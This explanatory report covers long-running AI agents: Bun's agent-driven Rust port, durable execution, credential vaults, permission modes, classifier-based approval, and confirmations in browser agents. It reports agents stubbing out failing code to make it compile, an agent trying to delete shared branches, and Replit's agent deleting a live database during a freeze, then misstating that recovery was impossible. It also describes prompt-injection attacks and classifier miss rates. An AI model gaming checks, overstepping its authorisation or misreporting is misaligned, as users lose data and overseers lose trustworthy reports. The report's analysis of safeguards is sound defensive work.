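The work consisted of about 50 workflows, each a loop with its own to-do list. One workflow translated files, another repaired compile errors, and later ones worked through failing tests. For each item, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 agents were working in four separate copies of the code.

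The first full-scale attempt went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing one copy of the code used git commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes, including each other's. Sumner had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours the agents stopped doing both. Some of Bun's own tests were so demanding that the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

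For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the workflow that had caused it instead of fixing the code by hand. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter, Gergely reports that agents worked through compile errors from midnight until 11:30 while Sumner and his team slept. Sumner's chart of the project shows nearly 800 commits between 1:00 and 4:00 that morning.

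Once the translated code compiled and ran, Bun's existing tests became the measure of progress. The Linux suite had about 60,000 tests, with more than a million individual checks. In the first two days of automated testing, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he confirmed himself that the tests were really running. At Anthropic's public prices, the tokens would have cost about $165,000.

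The port passed every test, but Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, all since fixed. In one, the ported code used a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could keep track of from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

### What existing tests made possible

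| Project | Agents at once | Time | What agents could check against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | About 2,000 at peak | About a week | Web standards, reference images, the Rust compiler | Displays pages with glitches |
| Cursor's move to React | Not stated | Over three weeks | Cursor's automated tests | Passed, with careful review still to come |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | Compiler test suites, GCC | Builds Linux, partly with GCC's help |
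| Bun in Rust | 64 at peak | 11 days | Bun's own test suite | Released and in use |

All four projects had something to check the work against that existed before the agents started. A test suite is especially useful to a large group of agents because each failing test is a separate task with a clear end, so nobody has to plan how to divide the work. The kernel had no such division at first, and 16 agents were no more useful than one until Carlini found a way to test parts of it separately.

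Tests also make up for the agents' lack of memory. A new agent can run them and find out what is still broken without knowing what hundreds of earlier sessions did. Tests that people wrote beforehand are also more reliable than an agent's progress notes, as long as agents can't change or skip them. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped any of Bun's tests.

Bun also had the advantage of tests that ran unchanged on the Rust version, because they were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and tested Bun as a finished program. The agents also had the complete Zig code to copy. In the browser project, agents had web standards to read and screenshots to compare with reference images, but nothing stopped them from adding code that didn't compile.

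The tests probably don't explain the whole difference in outcomes. Bun's agents used a newer model than the others, and Sumner steered the port closely, whereas nobody could steer Cursor's runs. Bun's agents were also translating an existing program, which is easier than designing one.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that the tests deserved so much trust. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) points out that the same suite missed the bugs that led Sumner to leave Zig, and asks why it should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed code. The 19 regressions support his doubt. "Unreviewed" is not quite accurate, because at least two agents reviewed each change and Sumner read a lot of the code, but no person read all of it.

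Kelley's objection is weaker here because the port was meant to behave like the old version, and the tests could check much of that. Sumner relied on Rust's compiler to catch the memory faults that the tests had missed. But about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust allows operations that its compiler can't fully check. Sumner's team has since put the code through 11 rounds of automated security review and tests its parsers continuously with generated inputs.

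Real-world use is better evidence than the tests. Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 17, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. Bun's first stable release in Rust followed that summer.

Gergely thinks other companies could repeat the port if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code well, an extremely robust test suite and money for tokens. Bun's tests had taken years to accumulate. A company without such a suite has to assemble the checks first, as Carlini did, or accept unverified code. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in large companies' products, writes that programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves is "a real concern".

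## Servers and sandboxes that keep a run alive

An agent running on a laptop stops when the laptop sleeps. According to Vercel's *Making every harness durable* (October 2026), this problem led to a wave of jokes about laptop lids and a spike in demand for the Mac mini, a small desktop computer that people can leave on.

An agent on a rented server can keep running after the user closes their laptop. But its process can still crash, the key it uses to reach another service can expire, and it may have to wait all weekend for a person to answer a question. A server with a permanent disk keeps the agent's files through all of this, but Vercel points out that it doesn't automatically record which model and tool calls had finished, or resume an interrupted turn.

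### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic launched Managed Agents, its hosted service, in early April 2026, according to Osmani. The customer defines the task, the tools and the limits, and Anthropic runs the agent loop. At first, Anthropic put the harness, the session record and the code that the agent wrote in one container, an isolated package of software with its own files.

When a container failed, the session was lost. When one froze, Anthropic's engineers couldn't easily tell from outside whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a dropped network packet or a dead container. Investigating meant opening a command line inside the container, which often held a customer's data, so in practice they couldn't debug it.

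Anthropic then separated the harness from the sandbox where the agent's code runs. The session became a log stored outside both, and the harness adds an entry to it for every model call, tool call and result.

If a sandbox fails, the harness reports this to the model as a tool error. If the model tries again, the harness can build a new sandbox from a standard recipe. The recipe can include a fresh copy of the project's code, but the agent would probably have to redo any edits it hadn't saved outside the old sandbox.

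If the harness fails, a new process takes the session's identifier, reads the log and continues from the last entry, without needing anything from the old process.

The log also makes it possible to recover details removed by compaction. The harness can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action, and put the details back into the context window. The agent or the harness still has to detect that something is missing.

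A session becomes idle while the agent waits for a person and, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*, also after the agent completes its work. A customer who checks only this status can't tell a finished migration from one that stopped in its first hour to ask a question. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that the company saves the state of an idle sandbox so that work can resume later.

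The new design also made sessions start faster. Previously every session had to wait for its container, even if the agent never ran any code. By Anthropic's own measurements, the median wait for the first token of a response fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%. A faster start matters most to someone waiting at a screen and makes almost no difference in a ten-hour run. Neither of the posts that report it gives the share of sessions that recover from a crash, which would be more useful to know.

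### Durable execution

Recovering a run from a log is a form of durable execution. The software saves the result of each step, and after a crash a new process reads the saved results and continues after the last completed step. Restate, which sells software for this, describes it as a way to write programs as if they could run forever without crashing.

The benefit grows quickly with the length of the run. Suppose a process crashes at random, once a day on average, and a job needs 30 hours of work. If every crash sent the agent back to the beginning, the expected time to finish would be

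24 × (e^(30/24) − 1) ≈ 60 hours.

If each step took five minutes and the agent lost only its current step, the expected time would be about 30 hours and 3 minutes. The calculation ignores restart time. It also exaggerates the usual loss, because an agent that restarts without a log will often find half-finished files on the disk.

Repeating an interrupted step is harmless if the agent was reading a file, but it can be expensive if it was sending money. Suppose an agent is paying a company's invoices overnight, including a printer's bill for $4,800. The harness records that the payment tool has started, the tool sends a request to the bank, and the bank transfers the money. The process then stops before the harness can record the bank's reply.

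A minute later, a new process opens the log and finds a payment with a start and no result. The log would look the same if the old process had crashed just before sending the request. The printer may be paid twice, for a total of $9,600, if the new process repeats the step, or may receive nothing if it assumes that the payment went through. Saving more often wouldn't remove the risk, because the transfer happens on the bank's computers and the record is on the company's, so a crash can always happen between the two.

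Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026) describes one way to resume an agent's run after a crash. Earendil, which develops the open-source coding agent Pi, released Pi Durable on October 1 as an experimental package for long-running agents. After a crash, a new process resends any interrupted model request, which uses tokens but has no external effects. It reruns an interrupted tool call only if the call is safe to repeat. Otherwise, it reports the interruption to the model.

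*How pi Designs an Agent That Can Run for a Long Time* examines the specification for a new version of Pi's runtime, which sets out such a rule in more detail. Each tool has a label, "safe" or "never", that indicates whether the harness may rerun it. The harness saves the label when the tool starts. After a crash, it reruns the tool only if both the saved label and the current one are "safe", since a programmer may have changed the tool in the meantime.

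| When the process dies | What storage contains | What the new process does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness records the start of the payment | The model's request to pay | Carries out the step from the beginning |
| After that, but before it saves the result | A start with no result | Reruns the tool if both labels are "safe"; otherwise records the call as interrupted |
| After it saves the result | A start and a result | Skips the step |

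The payment tool should have the label "never". The model then receives a notice that the payment was interrupted and can get a list of recent transfers from the bank, a request that is safe to repeat. This label keeps the harness from paying the printer twice by itself, but the model could still request a second payment without checking. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and software, takes a similar precaution. According to its *Durable recovery*, Cloudflare's agent software repairs any tool call that has no recorded result before contacting the model again, so that the model doesn't silently repeat the call.

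A tool can safely retry a payment by attaching the same unique identifier to every attempt, provided the bank recognises the identifier and returns the original result instead of transferring the money again. Earendil uses this method for jobs that people send to the agent. A program that submits "job-42" again after a crash receives the answer to the original job instead of starting another.

The specification also requires saving the number of failed attempts at each step. If the count were kept only in memory, it would reset to zero after every restart, and a request that kept crashing the process could use up tokens all night without reaching the limit on attempts.

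With all this saving, an ordinary exchange with one tool call writes six records to storage. Those writes are mostly overhead in a short conversation, but worthwhile in a job that runs for hours because they protect against losing work.

### How long a session can last

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, a hosting service from AWS, has some of the most explicit time limits. It normally gives each session a microVM, a small virtual computer. By default, it shuts this machine down after 15 idle minutes, or after eight hours even if the agent is busy, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*. The session can then continue on a new machine.

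AWS also offers larger machines called Instances, which can run for up to 14 days if the customer raises the default limit. InfoQ (2026) covered them in August and compared them with Microsoft's hosted agents, which restore a session's files after idle periods and restarts. An 11-day project like the port of Bun would fit on one Instance. As a single session on microVMs, it would need

11 × 24 / 8 = 33

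machines in succession.

AWS erases a microVM's memory when it shuts the machine down, so anything the agent needs later has to be stored elsewhere. In March 2026 the company introduced a preview of storage that keeps a session's files between machines. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) gives limits of 1 GB per session and 14 days of idle time. If an agent asks a question at 17:00 on Friday and gets an answer at 9:00 on Monday, its machine will have shut down at about 17:15 on Friday under the default settings, but with this storage a new machine can pick up the files.

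| Service | Stated duration | What survives an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore, microVMs | Up to 8 hours per machine | Up to 1 GB of files, with the preview storage |
| AgentCore, Instances | Up to 14 days | AWS promises "persistent sessions" |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | "Minutes or hours" | History, sandbox state and outputs |
| Cursor cloud agents | Eight-hour refactors | The run continues when the laptop closes |
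| Codex cloud | Typically 1 to 30 minutes at launch in 2025 | The run continues when the laptop closes |
| Google Agent Runtime | "Days at a time" | Conversation, event history and files |
| Cloudflare Agents | Days, weeks or months | Saved state, databases and schedules |

Only the AWS figures are limits the service enforces. The Cursor and Google entries come from Osmani's April 2026 account, which describes what the products can do without giving a maximum. The Codex entry is the typical task length that ForkLog reported at launch.

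Cloudflare's months and AWS's hours also measure different things. In *Long-running agents*, Cloudflare describes an agent that exists continuously but runs only from time to time. It sleeps after about two idle minutes and wakes when a message arrives or a scheduled task is due. Its saved data survives, but it loses open network requests and anything held only in memory. Cloudflare's cost comparison assumes that agents are active 1% of the time, or just over seven hours in 30 days.

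This arrangement suits an agent that spends days waiting for approvals, because the agent uses no computing power while it waits. Snowflake, which sells data software, instead lets users answer its agent's approval requests from a phone.

AWS allows an AgentCore job to run in the background for up to eight hours, but it closes any streaming connection after 60 minutes. Watching a full eight-hour job live would therefore require reconnecting at least seven times.

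### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent that pushes code or pays invoices needs access keys for the services it uses. Anthropic's first design kept those keys in the same container as the code the agent wrote. An attacker could tell the agent to reveal the keys by hiding instructions in a file or web page it would read, a technique called prompt injection. With the stolen keys, the attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions.

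Anthropic moved the keys out of the sandbox's reach. Giving each key fewer permissions would also limit the damage, but Anthropic didn't want to assume what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited key.

Managed Agents now stores most keys in a vault. When the agent uses an outside tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, a separate proxy program fetches the key and contacts the service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the key. For code repositories, Anthropic uses the key to set up the connection when the sandbox starts, so the agent can push changes without handling it.

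Command-line programs usually expect to find a key in their settings, so Anthropic gives them a meaningless placeholder. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the service replaces the placeholder with the real key as a request leaves the sandbox. The customer also lists the domains each key can be sent to, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. If an attacker tricks the agent into sending its settings to a website not on that list, the site receives only the placeholder. Docker, which makes container software, handles keys in its sandboxes the same way.

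The vault can also handle keys that expire. If a service issues keys that last an hour, a 30-hour run needs 30 of them. If a customer gives Anthropic the details needed to renew such a key, Anthropic renews it automatically. Without renewal, the agent's requests to that service would start to fail after the first hour.

Keeping keys away from the agent prevents the keys from being stolen, but the agent can still misuse them. If it mistakes a forged invoice for a real one and tries to pay it, the proxy will attach the company's bank key to the request, as it would for any other payment the agent is allowed to make.

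### Records for later review

A log that lets software resume a run also lets a person reconstruct it. Osmani writes that if nobody can reconstruct an agent's last 24 hours from stored data, the agent is only "a long-running shell script that happens to call an LLM". Anthropic's console displays each session as a timeline, where a reviewer can open any step and read the raw data.

Anthropic keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. Archiving a session preserves its history and blocks new messages, while deleting it permanently removes the log, the sandbox and any files the agent produced. A company that wants to investigate a bad run should therefore archive the session instead of deleting it. Customers with strict privacy rules may object to the storage. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says the service isn't eligible for the company's zero-data-retention option or for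 the agreements that American health providers need.

Companies that run Anthropic's agent software on their own servers must arrange their own storage. In its hosting guide, Anthropic tells them to set up one kind of storage for transcripts that must move between machines, and another for memory files and the agent's other work.

Browser agents need another kind of record because a log entry for a click may not show what the click did. According to AWS's *Session management*, a guide written while AgentCore was in preview, customers can record browser sessions and their network traffic, which would show what the browser sent to the website.

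Even a complete log records only what reached the harness. In the payment example, a reviewer would find that the payment started and that the process died before recording a result. The reviewer would have to check with the bank to learn whether the printer was paid.

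## Approval prompts and permission modes in coding agents

A server can keep an agent's process alive all night, but the agent still stops if it asks for permission and nobody answers. Suppose a coding agent needs approval once every five minutes. Over an eight-hour run that makes

8 × 60 / 5 = 96

prompts. If the programmer starts the agent at 18:00 and goes home, it stops at 18:05 and has five minutes of work to show in the morning. If she stays, she has to judge 96 commands, most of them routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* concedes that under the default settings of the time, a user couldn't start a large task "and walk away".

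### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too.

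Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A programmer who gets one prompt every five minutes would reach the 50th after four hours and ten minutes, and so would spend nearly half of an eight-hour shift past that point.

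Fatigue explains only part of this result, since five in six testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so programmers may be more careful with their own code.

Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". This allowed their agents to do almost anything without asking, since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

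### Permission and sandbox

A permission setting determines whether an agent may try an action, while a sandbox limits what that action can reach. Suppose a programmer lets an agent run her project's tests, and one test has a faulty clean-up step that deletes the wrong folder. Her permission doesn't prevent the deletion because it covers the test command. A sandbox that confines changes to the project folder prevents it if the wrong folder is outside the project. But the sandbox would still let the agent edit the payment pages, which are inside the project folder, even if the programmer didn't want them changed.

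Anthropic explains that the harness enforces permission rules regardless of what the model does, while instructions in the prompt only influence what the model tries to do.

A sandbox also reduces prompts, because the harness can let the agent act freely within it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports 84% fewer prompts after Claude Code gained a sandbox. That would leave about 15 of the 96 prompts, or roughly one every half hour, so an overnight run would still stop soon after the programmer leaves.

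### The modes of Claude Code

Claude Code has six permission modes. This table combines Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* with the later version of the same documentation:

| Mode | What runs without asking | What the harness holds back | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Most edits, commands and network access | The agent waits |
| acceptEdits | Also edits and common file commands in the working folder | Other commands | The agent waits |
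| plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the classifier approves | Edits, until the user approves a plan | The agent waits with its plan |
| auto | Reading, edits in the working folder, and whatever the classifier approves | Actions the classifier considers risky or unauthorised | The agent tries another way; after repeated blocks it waits |
| dontAsk | Reading, and actions the user approved in advance | Everything else | It never asks; the harness refuses |
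| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as deleting the home folder | The harness refuses after two minutes |

Users and companies can add their own rules. A "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode, including bypassPermissions.

The last column matters most to someone who plans to leave the agent running unattended. The agent can move on to other work if the harness treats an unanswered prompt as a refusal, but the run stops if the harness waits for an answer. The two-minute limit applies to prompts about commands that would delete critical folders, in both auto and bypassPermissions modes. After three of these prompts expire in one session, the harness immediately refuses any further ones.

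A scripted run cannot prompt the user for approval. It starts in Manual mode unless the programmer chooses another, and the harness then denies any action that needs approval, according to Anthropic's current documentation. If a programmer schedules a nightly job without choosing a mode, the agent may read many files but change none.

### The modes of Codex

Codex has separate settings for the sandbox and for approvals. The sandbox can be read-only, limited to the workspace (the project folder and some temporary folders), or off. The approval policy can be "untrusted", "on-request" or "never". OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists common combinations:

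| Sandbox and approval policy | What runs without asking | What needs approval | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, on-request | Reading files | Edits, commands, network access | The agent waits |
| Workspace, untrusted | Reading and editing files | Commands outside a trusted set | The agent waits |
| Workspace, on-request | Reading, editing and commands in the workspace | Edits elsewhere, network access | The agent waits |
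| Workspace, on-request, with Auto-review | The same | The same, but another agent decides | The run continues; if a review fails or times out, the action doesn't run |
| Read-only or workspace, never | Whatever the sandbox allows | Nothing, since Codex never asks | The agent does what it can within the sandbox |
| No sandbox, never | Everything | Nothing | The agent continues without limits |

OpenAI recommends the third combination for folders under version control.

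The "never" policy only turns off approval prompts; the sandbox limits still apply. An agent with this policy and a workspace sandbox can work all night without stopping. By default it has no network access, so if it needs a missing library, it can't download it and has to manage without. Only the settings in the last row remove both the prompts and the limits.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to skipping all approval prompts. A classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions, takes over most of the user's approvals. Reading files and editing code in the project folder don't need its approval, because reading changes nothing and a programmer can inspect and undo edits. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of further agents. If a user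 has pre-approved every Python command, auto mode suspends that rule so that the classifier still reviews those commands.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to approve something dangerous, and tool outputs, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans the tool outputs and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

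Auto mode's classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. In one example from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches (separate lines of work) from the shared remote copy of the code. Auto mode would block this because the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

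After a refusal, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. Auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In March, a scripted run ended at that point because nobody was there to answer the prompts. In the current version, the harness refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

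The review has two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and anything it flags goes to a second stage that reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, in 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
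| Misses, in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. For a long run, this trade is hard to avoid. With the fast filter alone, false alarms would bring an agent to the limit of 20 refusals after about

20 / 0.085 ≈ 235

harmless actions, and the prompts would return. With both stages, it would take about 5,000. Letting the agent continue after a refusal is just as important. If every false alarm ended the run, an agent with 1,000 harmless actions to perform would finish with probability

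0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is based on about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who read each one carefully.

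By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with human review. In the study of 1,053 testers, people approved most of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had let through, and testers stopped six that auto mode had let through. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans, and newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in it on every plan.

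Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work.

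Auto mode may stop enforcing a user's instructions during long runs. If a user tells the agent "don't push", the classifier blocks any attempt to send code to the shared repository. But the classifier finds this instruction by re-reading the conversation, and compaction may have removed it. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 for much the same purpose. It covers less than Anthropic's classifier, reviewing only requests to go beyond the sandbox or to use outside tools with side effects. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that the sandbox stays the same. A separate agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or denies the request. In August, OpenAI added a flag that lets users turn on Auto-review for a single session.

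Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the agents would have stopped 720 times instead of three. OpenAI puts the usual reduction at roughly 200-fold.

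Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real traffic, more than the 97% that Anthropic regards as a sign of inattention in people. When nearly every request is harmless, careful and careless reviewers both have high approval rates, so the share of dangerous requests they stop is a better measure. On artificial test cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attempts to leak data or run hostile code after a prompt injection.

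Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test both products against prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This difference is weak evidence about the two reviewers, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even with no reviewer. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the result. The results within OpenAI's product are more informative, since 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with neither sandbox nor reviewer. Together, the two safeguards therefore prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

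Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. In their own tests, it sometimes approved commands it shouldn't have. It also isn't meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. Catching such a model takes other methods, such as monitoring the whole run.

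### Skipping every prompt

Both developers advise against turning off all checks on an ordinary computer. Anthropic advises using bypassPermissions only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access, and warns that the mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". Claude Code shows a dialog for accepting responsibility the first time a user starts an interactive session in this mode. On Linux and macOS, it also does not start in this mode with administrator rights unless it detects that it is in a sandbox.

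OpenAI labels the equivalent Codex setting "not recommended". It accepts the setting inside a container that already provides isolation, but only for trusted code, because a malicious project could steal anything stored there, including the user's Codex credentials. OpenAI allows its own staff to use only the read-only and workspace sandboxes.

Replit's agent had already shown the risk of giving an agent access to a live database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing the agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

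When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and run commands without authorisation. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it is true, and the agent had just been wrong about the recovery.

Lemkin's freeze seems to have been only an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which limits what the agent can reach even when nobody has declared a freeze. It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. That mode could have enforced Lemkin's freeze as a permission setting if it had existed at the time.

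### Trusting a project

Permission settings can come from an untrusted source. Programmers often download other people's projects, which can include settings for a coding agent, such as hooks that run automatically. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making the harness wait for the user's decision before reading the project's settings.

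Codex ignores a project's settings, hooks and rules unless the user has marked the project as trusted, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Claude Code also ignores any project setting that would start a session in auto or bypassPermissions mode, so downloading a project with such a setting can't reduce the number of approval prompts the user sees.

In August 2026, the developers extended these controls. Codex CLI 0.147.0, released on August 7, blocks the use of credentials in untrusted projects (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). The next day, Claude Code added a trust prompt to the command that manages background agents, according to the release notes on Claude Marketplaces. GitHub's Copilot also added project-trust controls, and the same releases let agents run unattended for longer (Moore, 2026, *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*).

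A trust prompt appears far less often than a permission prompt, so people may read it more carefully. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. Users must reject some of those plans over design rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people still read prompts that cover more than the next command. However, a project's trust prompt appears before the agent has done anything, and users have to judge files they may not have opened.

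## Confirmation and takeover in browser and computer-use agents

A coding agent can edit files without asking because git keeps the old versions. A browser agent works mostly on other people's websites, where no such record exists. If it books the wrong flight, the airline may charge a fee to cancel, and if it emails the wrong person, it can't undo the disclosure once that person has read the message. Coding agents can also do lasting damage, for instance to a live database, but programmers can usually deny them access to it. A browser agent often can't do its job without taking a step that is hard to undo.

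### From screenshot to click

These agents use the same loop as coding agents, but at each pass the harness sends the model a new screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as a few keystrokes or a click at a given point on the screen. Some agents instead receive the page as text, including its links and form fields. The model then doesn't have to interpret pixels, but it misses anything that appears only in an image. ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025, had both a visual browser and a text browser.

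The first products were weak at reading text on the screen. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test in which Operator had to copy the first 60 letters of a virus's genome from a website. It found the right page in all ten attempts but got the letters wrong every time. It also made mistakes with access keys, because it nearly always read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting them. The same errors could affect booking references and card numbers, which are shorter but also useless if one character is wrong.

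### Booking a trip in 2025

Suppose a user going to a conference in Lisbon asks an agent to find the dates in her webmail, book a flight and a hotel, email the itinerary to a colleague, and move money from her savings account to cover the cost. OpenAI built four kinds of interruption into Operator for tasks like this: confirmation, takeover, watch mode and refusal. ChatGPT agent kept all four.

| Step | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
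|---|---|---|
| Find the dates in webmail | Works only while she watches | Works only while she watches, for the rest of the run |
| Compare flights and hotels | Proceeds | Proceeds, but she must watch if it has already opened her webmail |
| Sign in to the airline's site | Hands over the browser | Hands over the browser |
| Enter the card details | Hands over the browser | Hands over the browser |
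| Complete the purchase | Asks for confirmation | Asks for confirmation |
| Email the itinerary | Asks, while she watches | Asks, while she watches |
| Transfer the savings | Refuses | Refuses |

During a takeover, the user operates the remote browser and OpenAI takes no screenshots, so the model doesn't see her password. When she hands back control, the agent tries to continue from where it stopped, but according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, it sometimes has to restart the run or ask her again.

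Watch mode pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. In Operator it applied to certain sites, such as email services. In ChatGPT agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it applies to the rest of the run once the agent has used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as an email account. How long the user must stay therefore depends on when the agent first enters such a context. If it looks up conference dates in the user's webmail before searching for flights, she has to stay active on the page for the whole search. If she types the dates into her request, she can leave until the agent reaches the airline's sign-in page.

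According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside description of the product, the agent could ask the user for feedback and in some cases continue without an answer. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the last version of Operator.

### Errors and missed confirmations

Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator's model 100 prompts resembling tasks that users might assign. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

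OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. The two figures are so close that the first probably assumes the user notices a mistake whenever the agent asks. If she does, and the 92% applies equally to tasks that go wrong, five serious mistakes in 100 tasks fall to 0.4. If she notices only half, the number is

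5 × (1 − 0.92 × 0.5) = 2.7.

The second assumption seems more realistic to me than the first because of approval fatigue. A user can easily approve a Lisbon flight without noticing that the return date is in the wrong month.

Later versions asked for confirmation about as often overall, and more reliably before financial transactions. OpenAI's *o3 CUA system card*, which covers the May 2025 Operator model, reports a confirmation rate of 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions in the test set. ChatGPT agent's overall rate was 91%, though OpenAI said flaws in the test made this an underestimate. The agent asked before every financial transaction and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

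These figures are now historical because OpenAI has withdrawn both products. According to the current guide, their successor requires confirmation before bookings and payments, but the guide includes no error rate or rate of missed confirmations.

### Hostile web pages

A browser agent reads pages written by strangers, and any page may contain a prompt injection. While comparing hotels in Lisbon, the agent might open a page with a fake review that tells it to find a password-reset code in the user's email and send it to another website. A person would recognise that this is odd for a hotel review. The model receives the review and the user's request in the same input, and may act on either.

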